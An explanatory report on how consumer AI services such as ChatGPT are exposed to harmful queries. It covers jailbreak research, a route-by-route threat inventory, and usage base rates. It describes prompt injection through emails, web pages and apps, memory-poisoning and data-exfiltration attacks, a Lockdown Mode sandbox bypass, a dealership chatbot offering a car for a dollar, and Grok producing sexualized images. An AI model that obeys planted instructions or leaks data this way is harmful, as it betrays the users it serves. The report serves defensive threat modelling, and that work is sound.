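# How consumer services such as ChatGPT expose language models to harmful queries

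## What changes when a language model becomes a public service

ChatGPT is a service for talking to a large language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to text. OpenAI released it to the public as a free research preview in November 2022. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests, but warned that it would still "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its answers could change when a user reworded or repeated a question. A separate filter would warn about or block some unsafe content, but OpenAI expected it to miss some of that content and flag some harmless text.

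Safeguards have improved since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A company that offers a model to the public therefore has to plan for one that refuses most harmful requests, but not all.

### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. The layers process text and produce a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers start with pretraining, in which they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. Rescorla (2026), in *What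 policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of "four score and seven", after which a trained model should rate "years" as most likely. By the end of pretraining, the weights encode a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, medicine and computer security, and the model has not yet been trained to withhold any of it.

Refusal comes from a second, much smaller round of training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers the model had given to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and adjusted the chat model's weights so that its answers scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the trainers rank a refusal above instructions for a crime, the model becomes more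 likely to refuse similar requests.

A language model's response to a harmful query can vary with chance and with the query's wording, because nothing in the model's weights works like a rule that checks each request against a list of forbidden subjects.

The same request can get different results because the software usually draws each word at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the likeliest. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). Each model received each request 20 times, at four temperatures. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the result changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even at temperature zero, where the software always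 takes the likeliest word, results changed for 5 to 12% of the requests. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the model that graded the answers. In the one model that Larsen broke down by subject, results changed most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. The percentages do not carry over to the leading services, which run much larger models, though these services also draw words at random.

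Rewording a harmful request can make a model more likely to answer it. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. They tested 16 models and counted a request as successful if it drew a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries. With the form that worked best against each model, the success rate was between 15 and 71 percentage points higher than with plain commands. Where the researchers examined internal activity, they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in every form, so the rewording had not hidden the meaning from the models. When they artificially strengthened the internal signal for "this is a command" in one small model, it refused every reworded harmful request it had previously answered.

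Whether these models refused a request had come to depend partly on its grammar, probably because the public training sets that the researchers examined consist largely of commands. Training on more varied sentences cut the highest attack success rate from 85% to 8%, but this fix was possible only after someone had found the problem.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of why safety training leaves gaps, and proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a query in which refusing would conflict with the first two. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. A larger model may have more of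 these gaps. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand one kind of encoded text, while the more capable GPT-4 understood it and answered some harmful requests written that way.

To test the idea, the researchers took 32 harmful requests based on safety testing by OpenAI and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When the requests were sent unaltered, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. The researchers then tried about 30 ways of disguising or reframing the requests. On each model, every request succeeded with at least one of them. The answers were not graded for accuracy, so the experiment measures how refusal fails but not how much an attacker would gain.

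Later work has explained more of the gaps and made many of them harder to exploit, without closing them. Trained refusal is strongest in the first few words of an answer, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this is because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so training changes little after that point. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques still exploit mismatched generalization. In August 2026, the research organization FAR.AI found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* that multiple frontier models fell short of a minimal standard for resisting readily accessible jailbreaks related to weapons and cyberattacks.

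### Terms for describing an attack

A provider is the company that runs a model and answers requests to it. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product, such as an airline that uses one in its booking assistant. A query is one request to the model plus everything the model reads with it, such as earlier messages and attached files.

A harmful query is one whose full answer would help someone do serious harm to others or to themselves. For example, a man might ask for an email that imitates his grandmother's bank and tricks her into revealing her password. The definition depends on what the answer would make possible, so the same request from a fraud-awareness trainer also counts.

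Safeguards are the measures that stop or limit harmful answers, including training, filters, account rules and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a query so that these safeguards fail. If the man is refused, recasts his request as a scene in a novel and gets his email, he has found a jailbreak. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let P be a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and T(P) the attacker's altered version. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer to T(P) fulfills the intent of P. Graders therefore have to compare the answer with the original request, because the altered one may look unrelated.

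In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. In Rescorla's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the inbox, and text inside a malicious email causes the assistant to send the user's mail to a stranger. Attacks of both kinds need only text. Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model's design and no access to the machines it runs on, which greatly lowers the barrier to entry.

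A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can send something in or get something out. For a house, that means the doors, windows and letterbox. For an AI system, a diagram in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* shows inputs and outputs, plugins, connected outside systems and the training data.

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who attacks, what they want, what they can do and what counts as failure. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants an answer the model has learned to withhold. This attacker works through the chat window and can adjust each attempt after reading the last reply, but cannot see the model's weights or edit the conversation's history. The model fails if it gives any on-topic answer.

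### One message on its way through a service

Suppose someone opens a chat app and asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The person asking might be the parent of a toddler or someone who means to hurt a flatmate. The message will typically pass through six stages, though the details differ between services.

When a harmful query comes from a user's account, the provider has an email address or phone number, a record of any past violations, and perhaps a payment card. It does not know why the person is asking, or whether the same person holds three other accounts. If the record shows repeated violations, Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to that user. It also banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). When the query comes through a deployer's product, the provider may know much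 less. Anthropic lets deployers decide whether to pass on an identifier for each end user, and without one the messages of a thousand customers can look like the traffic of a single business.

The input classifier, a smaller automated system that flags queries that look harmful, comes next. It judges the text of a query before any answer exists, so it can't distinguish between users who type the same question about cleaning products for different reasons. Anthropic also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, which detects only images that somebody has already catalogued. Deployers can add their own screen. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* describes using a model to judge a user's input before the main model receives it. The screening model also has safety classifiers, which may block the request, and Anthropic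 advises deployers to treat such a refusal as a verdict of "harmful". Wei and colleagues stressed that a filter less capable than the main model will miss requests that only the main model can decode.

The service then puts a system prompt in front of the message. The provider or the deployer supplies these instructions, and users do not normally see them. An airline's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only flights. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add further instructions at this point to steer the reply. But the system prompt is written before the user's question arrives, and any later addition depends on a classifier that may be wrong. The system prompt is also weak protection because the model processes it as text, much as it does the user's message. Rescorla notes that researchers have repeatedly gotten models to reveal their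 system prompts, and repeats the advice of OWASP, a software security organization, not to treat them as secrets or security controls.

The model has the fullest view of the conversation, which includes the hidden instructions, the earlier messages, any files and the question itself. It cannot check a claim such as "I am a toxicologist". Without a memory feature, it cannot see what the same person asked yesterday. Some providers monitor the model's internal activity while it works, and OpenAI added classifiers for this purpose with GPT-5.6.

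An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it. This can catch a harmful answer to a query that looked innocent. But if somebody has spread a task over several conversations, the classifier has only one piece of it.

Finally, the provider can search its logs across conversations and accounts for patterns that no single message would show. OpenAI counts this offline detection as a separate layer. It is slow, and the user has usually received the answer by the time it happens. The logs also cover only the provider's own service, so they don't record what the person did elsewhere afterward or what they asked another company's model.

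The question about cleaners will most likely pass every stage, and it should. Manufacturers print the warning on the bottle.

### From a laboratory test to a public launch

In a typical laboratory test, a team sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests, often once each, and counts the refusals. Trying each request only once can mislead even about the requests on the list. For one of Larsen's models, a single try matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 92.5% of the time. In a public service, requests are not limited to a list, and they keep coming for as long as the service runs. Users who are refused can try again, and those who get what they wanted have no reason to report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use. It cites one crowd-sourced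 effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Laboratory tests can also overstate how often a public service would give harmful answers. Larsen and Klerings and colleagues tested models without account checks or classifiers, and a commercial product with those safeguards should let fewer harmful answers through. Its provider can also change the filters for everyone at once, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. OpenAI used ChatGPT's 2022 launch partly to find out what needed changing, and asked users to report harmful outputs and the filter's mistakes.

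When a language model becomes a public service, more people use it, and a few of them want help causing harm. The number of attempts grows faster than the number of users, because each person can try many times. The provider also opens new routes for attack as it adds file uploads, web search and tools that let the model read email or run commands. The model itself becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Users also share the jailbreaks that work. Wei and colleagues took four of the jailbreaks they tested from a public website, choosing those with the most votes and the highest scores.

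## Listing every route by which text reaches the model

A threat model has to begin by identifying every source of text in a query. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, nearly all the text came from OpenAI's instructions and the person typing. By December 2026, ChatGPT could also take in files, photographs, speech, saved notes about the user, web pages, email and messages from workplace apps. Each route allows a different set of people to supply text to the model.

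A team can make the inventory by starting at the model and working backward. It runs a query from a test account with every feature switched on, prints all the text that reached the model, and writes beside each piece who could have written it. If nobody on the team can say where a piece came from, the list is missing a route. The team then lists every place the answer can go, such as the user's screen, a saved memory, a web request or an outgoing email. It should repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a feature, because new features tend to connect to old ones.

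### Routes into a general-purpose assistant

The table covers a typical assistant with all the common features. The harmful queries are invented, and the safeguards differ between providers.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who can see it | Safeguards that usually apply | What a harmful query might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | The user | The user and the provider | Account record, classifiers, trained refusal, log searches | A request for a poison that doctors would miss |
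| Uploaded files and images | The user, or whoever made the file | The provider, and the user, who may not have read it all | Trained refusal, matching against known illegal images, classifiers that can read the format | A photo of a colleague, with a request to remove her clothes |
| Voice | The user, or anyone near the microphone | The provider, and the user if the service shows a transcript | The same as for the chat box, if they work on speech | A spoken request for help tracking an ex-partner's phone |
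| Stored memory | The software, drawing on earlier chats, files and apps | The provider, and the user if they look in the settings | Controls for viewing and deleting memories | A saved claim to be a nurse and, weeks later, a question about fatal doses |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment online | Anyone, though the user often sees only the model's summary | Limits on web access, training against planted instructions | A page with hidden text that tells the model to send the user's files to a stranger |
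| Connected email and apps | Anyone who can send the user a message, and the app's developer | The user, the sender, the app's company and the provider | Approval prompts, limits on what the app may do | An email that tells the assistant to forward password-reset messages |
| Third-party products built on the model | The deployer writes the instructions and its customer writes the question | The deployer and the provider, which may not know who the customer is | The provider's training and classifiers, plus anything the deployer adds | The poison question, typed into a shop's help window |
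| Agents that act | The user sets the goal, and websites, files and tools supply the rest | The user sees the result and perhaps a log of actions | Approval for sensitive actions, isolation from other systems, monitoring | An instruction to find a woman's home address and post it on forums |

Text that enters by one route can later reach the model by another. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may save relevant information from a connected app to memory, unless the app or source prevents it. Other apps may later use those memories when responding to the user. A sentence from a stranger's email could turn up weeks later in an unrelated conversation, when the user may have forgotten where it came from.

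*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes an attack, developed by researchers at the security company Radware, that planted entries in the long-term memory ChatGPT keeps for a user. Its effects could therefore outlast the conversation in which it began. The attack also sent the stolen data directly from ChatGPT's servers, so an employer that monitored only its staff's computers would have found no sign of a breach.

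A voice conversation in ChatGPT can use the apps that the user has connected, so anyone adding voice to an inventory has to consider all the text those apps bring in. The user still has to review on screen any action that needs approval.

Text can also reach the model when nobody is using ChatGPT. Eligible users can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. The user wrote the task's instructions earlier, perhaps months ago. When an email starts the task, the newest text in the query comes from the sender, who can be a stranger and can write at any time. If the task reaches an action that requires approval, OpenAI pauses it until the user has reviewed the action.

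### Harmful users and planted instructions

A user who asks for help poisoning someone and a stranger who hides instructions in an email are both trying to get the model to do something harmful, but stopping them requires different safeguards.

When the user is the attacker, the harm usually comes from the answer itself. Someone who wants instructions for a poison only has to read them on the screen, so cutting off the model's internet access won't stop them. Refusals and classifiers can help, because such requests often have a recognizable subject. The provider can also suspend the account.

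In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim, so suspending the account can punish the wrong person. The injected text may also look ordinary. A user might reasonably type "Forward my latest invoice to this address", but a stranger could hide the same sentence in a calendar invitation to steal the invoice. A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects would pass it in both cases, because the difference lies in who wrote the instruction and whether they had the right to give it. Safeguards therefore have to track where text came from or limit what the model can do after reading text from strangers.

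Developers of a product with connected apps have to assume both kinds of attack, because the apps bring in strangers' text and anyone with an account can still type in the chat box. Connected apps also make harmful users more dangerous. Without them, a model can write a fraudulent email, but the user has to send it. If the model is connected to the user's email account, it may also be able to send the email, and do the same for everyone on a list.

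The two kinds of attack can also look the same in the logs. If an uploaded document contains a harmful instruction, the user may have put it there to get around a filter on typed text, or may have downloaded the document without reading it. An investigator would need the file, its origin and the rest of the conversation to tell which happened, and even those may not be enough.

### ChatGPT's plugins in 2023 and its apps now

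Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) made an early attempt at a full inventory in *LLM Platform Security*. They studied the plugins that OpenAI introduced in March 2023, which let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT. A travel company's plugin, for instance, could look up flights during a conversation.

Each plugin came with a short file that described it twice, once for people and once for the model. ChatGPT added the model's version to the conversation as soon as a user switched the plugin on, and used it to decide when to call the plugin. So the plugin's developer wrote part of every query in that conversation, in text the user would not normally see. A dishonest developer could have written a description for the model that didn't match the one for users.

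The researchers began with attacks already known from websites, phones and smart-home devices. Assuming no trust between plugins, users and the platform, they listed what each could do and how each might use those abilities against the others. To check their ideas against real products, they downloaded the descriptions and technical specifications of 268 plugins available on June 6, 2023, and reviewed them manually. When a plugin looked capable of an attack on their list, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They added new attacks as they found them and revised any that did not work. The three authors met several times over two months to debate the categories.

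Iqbal and colleagues listed 16 attacker goals, and for 12 of them found at least one plugin that could achieve the goal. By their count, 37 plugins could have manipulated users, 35 could have harvested personal data and 27 could have taken over a user's account with another service. Only six could have taken control of the ChatGPT session itself.

Two plugins for managing servers requested access to users' machines, and one requested a password or private key. A plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions included an instruction for the model to always reply in English. Once a user had enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. A shopping plugin whose description mentioned Amazon received requests from users who hadn't asked for a third-party service.

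These counts do not show that anyone carried out an attack. The researchers were looking for capabilities, and they note that bugs, careless design or the limits of the plugin system could explain what they found. The English-only instruction was probably a developer's convenience, but a hostile instruction could have reached the model the same way. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and the researchers disagreed. At least one plugin developer told them that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, and that OpenAI, the only party able to fix it, had not done so.

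The taxonomy also has a gap when used as a threat model for harmful queries. It covers only attacks that users, plugins and the platform make on each other, so it has no category for someone who asks the model for help hurting an outsider, such as a neighbor. That boundary was reasonable because Iqbal and colleagues were studying platform security, but a provider using their list would have to add users who ask for help harming others.

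Those plugins no longer exist in that form. OpenAI first replaced them with "actions" inside custom versions of ChatGPT. According to the software company Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?*, OpenAI also built separate connectors to outside services, later renamed them apps, and moved the app directory into a new plugin directory on July 9, 2026. An app now connects ChatGPT to an outside service such as Google Drive, while a plugin is a package that can contain apps, reusable skills or both. The meaning of "plugin" may therefore differ between documents from 2023 and 2026.

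The newer system has some of the controls that Iqbal and colleagues recommended, including permissions. Users can choose whether ChatGPT asks before every action or only before riskier ones. Some apps also have a setting that allows all actions, but OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Users must confirm each financial transaction separately. According to OpenAI's *App security whitepaper*, apps' interactive panels run in a sandbox that isolates them from other data, and they get no permissions beyond those of the app's declared tools.

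Permission settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval, but not what an app can reach once approved. People who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. An app can receive relevant parts of the conversation and the user's memories, along with an approximate location. ChatGPT can also use what it finds in an app to write a web search, so an inventory should list web search as a route by which information can leave as well as enter.

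Companies can also connect custom tools to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how administrators, and authorized developers in some workspaces, can connect servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. These tools may change records as well as read them. The server's operator, who may be outside the company, decides what text it returns to the model.

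### Products built on someone else's model

A deployer's system prompt can make a model stricter or more permissive. For example, a company that trains security staff might tell the model that all users are professionals, which could lead it to answer questions it would refuse elsewhere. A provider's tests of its own chat app may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behavior in a deployer's product. Differences in deployers' instructions also complicate any forecast that has to cover many of them.

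The deployer usually knows more than the provider about the person asking. It may have a customer account, an order history or at least a record of earlier visits. Unless the deployer passes on an identifier for each end user, the provider may have to cut off all of the deployer's customers to stop one. The deployer should also keep its own logs, because the provider may not be watching for repeat offenders.

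In December 2023, the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had a chat window from Fullpath, which sells software to dealers. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars there when he noticed that the window was "powered by ChatGPT", he told Business Insider in an interview quoted in Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*. People soon began asking it about things other than cars. On December 17 another visitor, Chris Bakke, posted a conversation in which the chatbot agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and called this "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*.

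The evidence for this case is mostly screenshots. *Chevy Dealers AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords Gave Free Access to ChatGPT* reports that the car news site behind the article tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts and found that they refused anything unrelated to cars. The site could not prove that the chatbots had ever given visitors largely unrestricted access. Fullpath's chief executive did not deny the episode. Gizmodo reported him as saying that visitors had spent hours trying to provoke the chatbot, that it had resisted many of the attempts, and that it had never disclosed confidential dealership data.

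The dealership case belongs in the inventory because people could ask the chatbot harmful questions. The offer of a car for a dollar didn't involve one, and nobody got a car at that price. But a dealer's chat window that answers questions about anything gives people free, anonymous access to a general-purpose model, and someone could use it to ask about poisons. Three companies would then have a part in handling the question. The dealership owns the website, Fullpath writes the instructions and holds the logs, and OpenAI runs the model. They need to agree in advance who looks for such questions and who responds.

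### Image editing inside X

The social network X had a much more serious problem after December 29, 2025, when it launched a feature that let people edit images with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could request a change to a photograph in a few words, and many asked for sexualized pictures of women and children, which they could then share on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. That is roughly 190 a minute. The group examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million posts, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. It judged 65% of the sampled images to be sexualized and 0.5% likely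 to depict children. Applied to all 4.6 million, these shares give about 3 million sexualized images and 23,000 likely to depict children.

In a separate study, the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. Google's Gemini, an AI model, estimated that 2% of the people were 18 or younger.

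These figures count different things, so averaging them would be misleading. A swimsuit photograph counts as minimal attire even if it is not sexualized. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, so its figure of three million may include images made with consent. Its estimate for children is less certain than its total because it rests on about 100 posts in the sample. Even so, the volume is far too large to blame on a few determined attackers.

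A request to edit a photograph to put someone in a bikini may involve three people. One writes the request, another may have posted the photograph, and a third appears in it without having written anything. The request contains no alarming words, so a classifier that reads only the text has little evidence of harm. Checking the photograph as well would help with images of children, but it would not show whether an adult had agreed, so a cautious provider might decide not to edit real people this way.

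X restricted the feature in stages. On January 9 it limited image generation through Grok on X to paying users, which left the route open to fewer people. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. X restricted the creation of such images by jurisdiction, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Both measurements stopped before January 9, so they don't cover the effects of these restrictions.

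Regulators acted while X was making these changes. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12 into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. On January 15 it welcomed X's new measures but kept the investigation open. Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect on January 12, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). California also opened an investigation into sexualized images of children.

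SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reported that the UK's technology secretary had acknowledged that existing law did not cover every chatbot and had asked officials to examine the gap. Where a model appears can therefore affect which rules apply to it. Grok also has its own website, which needs a separate row in the inventory because a restriction inside X does not necessarily apply there.

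### Closing the ways out with Lockdown Mode

OpenAI cannot control what strangers write on web pages or in emails, so it offers Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting meant to stop stolen information from being sent out. It introduced the setting for large organizations on February 13, 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on June 4, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says most users don't need the setting and recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams.

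The software developer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system with access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through a prompt injection. An assistant can hardly be useful without private data or outside text, so Lockdown Mode restricts the ways it can send information out.

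Lockdown Mode does this with fixed limits in the software around the model. Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed, but some will get through. Software that blocks an outgoing request works even if the model has been fooled. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of live ones. It cannot use agent mode or deep research, download files for analysis, or let code from its Canvas editor reach the network. It may also stop showing images in ordinary replies, because fetching an image from a web address can send information to whoever controls that address.

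OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists memory, file uploads and the sharing of conversations as unchanged by the setting, which also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat. Even with it on, an instruction planted in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting also does not stop a user from getting harmful information, since the answer still appears on the screen.

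In workspaces that an organization manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off every app, so administrators have to judge each one. OpenAI advises them not to enable write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For example, if an assistant adds a comment to a shared document that outsiders can see, the comment could leak private data without any suspicious web request.

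In November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a weakness in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page inside a conversation. A sandbox should stop the preview from contacting outside addresses without the user's consent, but Check Point found that pop-up windows could escape it. An attacker could have used this to steal chat data, display a fake update notice or deliver malicious software. In the desktop app, the theft could have happened without the user clicking anything, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI had fixed the flaw on September 18, about seven weeks before the public report.

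The weakness was in the application around the model, so better refusal training would not have removed it. Lockdown Mode restricted browsing, downloads and other obvious connections, but the preview offered another way to reach the network. Check Point advised organizations to treat applications, connectors and the other components around a model as part of the attack surface, TechRadar reported in *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

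A week before Check Point's report, another company, Parameter Labs, described a different flaw in the same preview feature. An attacker could share a public ChatGPT conversation and, if the recipient opened the preview, act within ChatGPT as that person. Shared conversations therefore need their own row in the inventory. They arrive as links to ChatGPT's website, which makes them look safer than links to an unfamiliar page, but a stranger may have written everything in them.

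### Signs that a route is missing

The clearest sign of a gap in the safeguards is that the same request gets different treatment depending on how it arrives. Suppose a deployer screens typed messages with a classifier and later adds photo uploads, but the classifier still receives only the typed text. A user who types a harmful request gets a refusal, while another who uploads a photo of a handwritten copy gets an answer. The dashboard won't show the problem, because it counts only what the classifier reads. To find such gaps, a team can send the same test requests by every route on the list and compare refusal rates. A large difference may mean that a safeguard is missing, though the model may also respond differently to images or speech.

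Another sign is an attack that works again after a fix. Radware found a way to steal data through ChatGPT's deep research feature, and OpenAI blocked it. Radware then got around the block with modest effort, using the revised attack that also wrote to memory. OpenAI had stopped one technique, but strangers' text could still reach the model and data could still be sent out.

Teams sometimes list the routes by which data enters a system more carefully than the routes by which it leaves. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* describes another case, in which a single malicious prompt could turn an ordinary ChatGPT conversation into a hidden channel that sent the user's messages and uploaded files to an outsider without warning the user or asking for approval. ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked ordinary internet connections, but data could still leave by another route, which OpenAI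 has since closed.

Investigators may also find a harmful answer that the user's message doesn't explain. If the logs contain only typed messages and replies, investigators won't see an instruction planted in another source, such as an email, and the user will look responsible. The provider may then ban the victim and leave the attacker's email in the inbox. The logs therefore need to record which file, page, memory or app supplied each piece of text.

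## Estimating how many harmful queries will arrive

After listing the routes, a team has to estimate how many harmful queries will arrive through them, because its safeguards and staff have to handle that number. The team multiplies the volume of use by the base rate, which is the share of queries or users that is harmful. In a very large service, even a tiny base rate means many harmful queries. If users send three billion messages a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the provider receives 300,000 harmful messages a day.

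### How many people use ChatGPT, and how much they send

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, gives the company's latest total as 1.2 billion weekly users. News reports had mentioned a billion since the summer, but they did not all count the same thing. In July, TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) described ChatGPT as close to a billion weekly users, based on internal figures obtained by The Information. On July 31, OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" without saying "weekly", and CTV News reported that the figure covered all the company's AI products, including Codex.

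The figure to cite for ChatGPT alone is "more than 1 billion weekly active users", from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an August 31 post about advertising. On September 8, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), gave the same number for the company's products together in *The Work Now Within Reach*. The 1.2 billion announced at DevDay is a "collective" figure that may also include people who use only Codex, so a cautious planner would assume between 1 and 1.2 billion users for ChatGPT.

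Some of these users are the same person counted more than once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI counted signed-in users by their logins and everyone else by browser cookies. It could count someone twice if they had two accounts or had cleared their cookies. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. The difference between users and people matters most for those the provider has banned, since anyone who returns with a new account looks like a new user.

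The message totals are older. In August 2025 OpenAI said users were sending more than three billion messages a day, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a figure of over 2.5 billion for mid-2025, from a study of consumer use. With about 700 million weekly users at the time, that is 25 to 30 messages per user per week. If that average still holds, 1.2 billion users send roughly 4.3 to 5.1 billion messages a day.

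The average may have risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Adding 50% to the estimate would be wrong, though, because the 2025 average already included many long-standing users. The analysis also left out banned users and anyone under 18, so it can't show whether people who break the rules send more messages over time.

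The examples below use a low figure of three billion messages a day and a high figure of five billion. Both figures undercount queries, because an agent may query the model dozens of times to respond to a single message and because they exclude traffic from deployers' products.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the most useful official base rates. It estimates the share of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week, and the share of messages that do. The table applies those shares to recent totals.

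| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number if there are 1.2 billion users | Share of messages | Number per day if there are 3 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% | 300,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% | 900,000 |

OpenAI produced the shares by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and using a detection system to look for matches in real traffic. OpenAI has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change. Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

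In the first row, multiplying 1.2 billion weekly users by 0.0015 gives 1.8 million accounts with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in one week. With one billion users, the result is 1.5 million. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the percentage, which gives 1.2 million. The two higher estimates assume that the percentage has stayed the same for more than a year while the user base grew by up to half, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that assumption.

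An estimate this large rules out some responses, such as having people review every case. If each review took five minutes (an invented figure), 1.8 million cases a week would take 150,000 hours, or 3,750 people working full time on this one category. The model itself therefore has to handle most of these conversations well.

The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one without following accounts over time. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week.

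Many of the messages in OpenAI's 0.05% are not harmful queries. Someone who writes "I don't want to be here any more" has not asked for anything dangerous, and a full answer would be kind. The message would be a harmful query if it asked for a suicide method. The 0.05% includes both kinds of message, as well as messages with only implicit signs, so it measures distress and can't be used as the base rate of harmful queries.

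### Bans, child-safety reports and old chat collections

Providers also publish counts of the enforcement actions they take. Anthropic, for example, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. To turn that count into a base rate, a planner would need to know how many accounts were active in the same six months and how many of the bans were for harmful queries, since companies also ban accounts for spam and payment fraud. The number of bans may also exceed the number of people banned, because one person may open many accounts.

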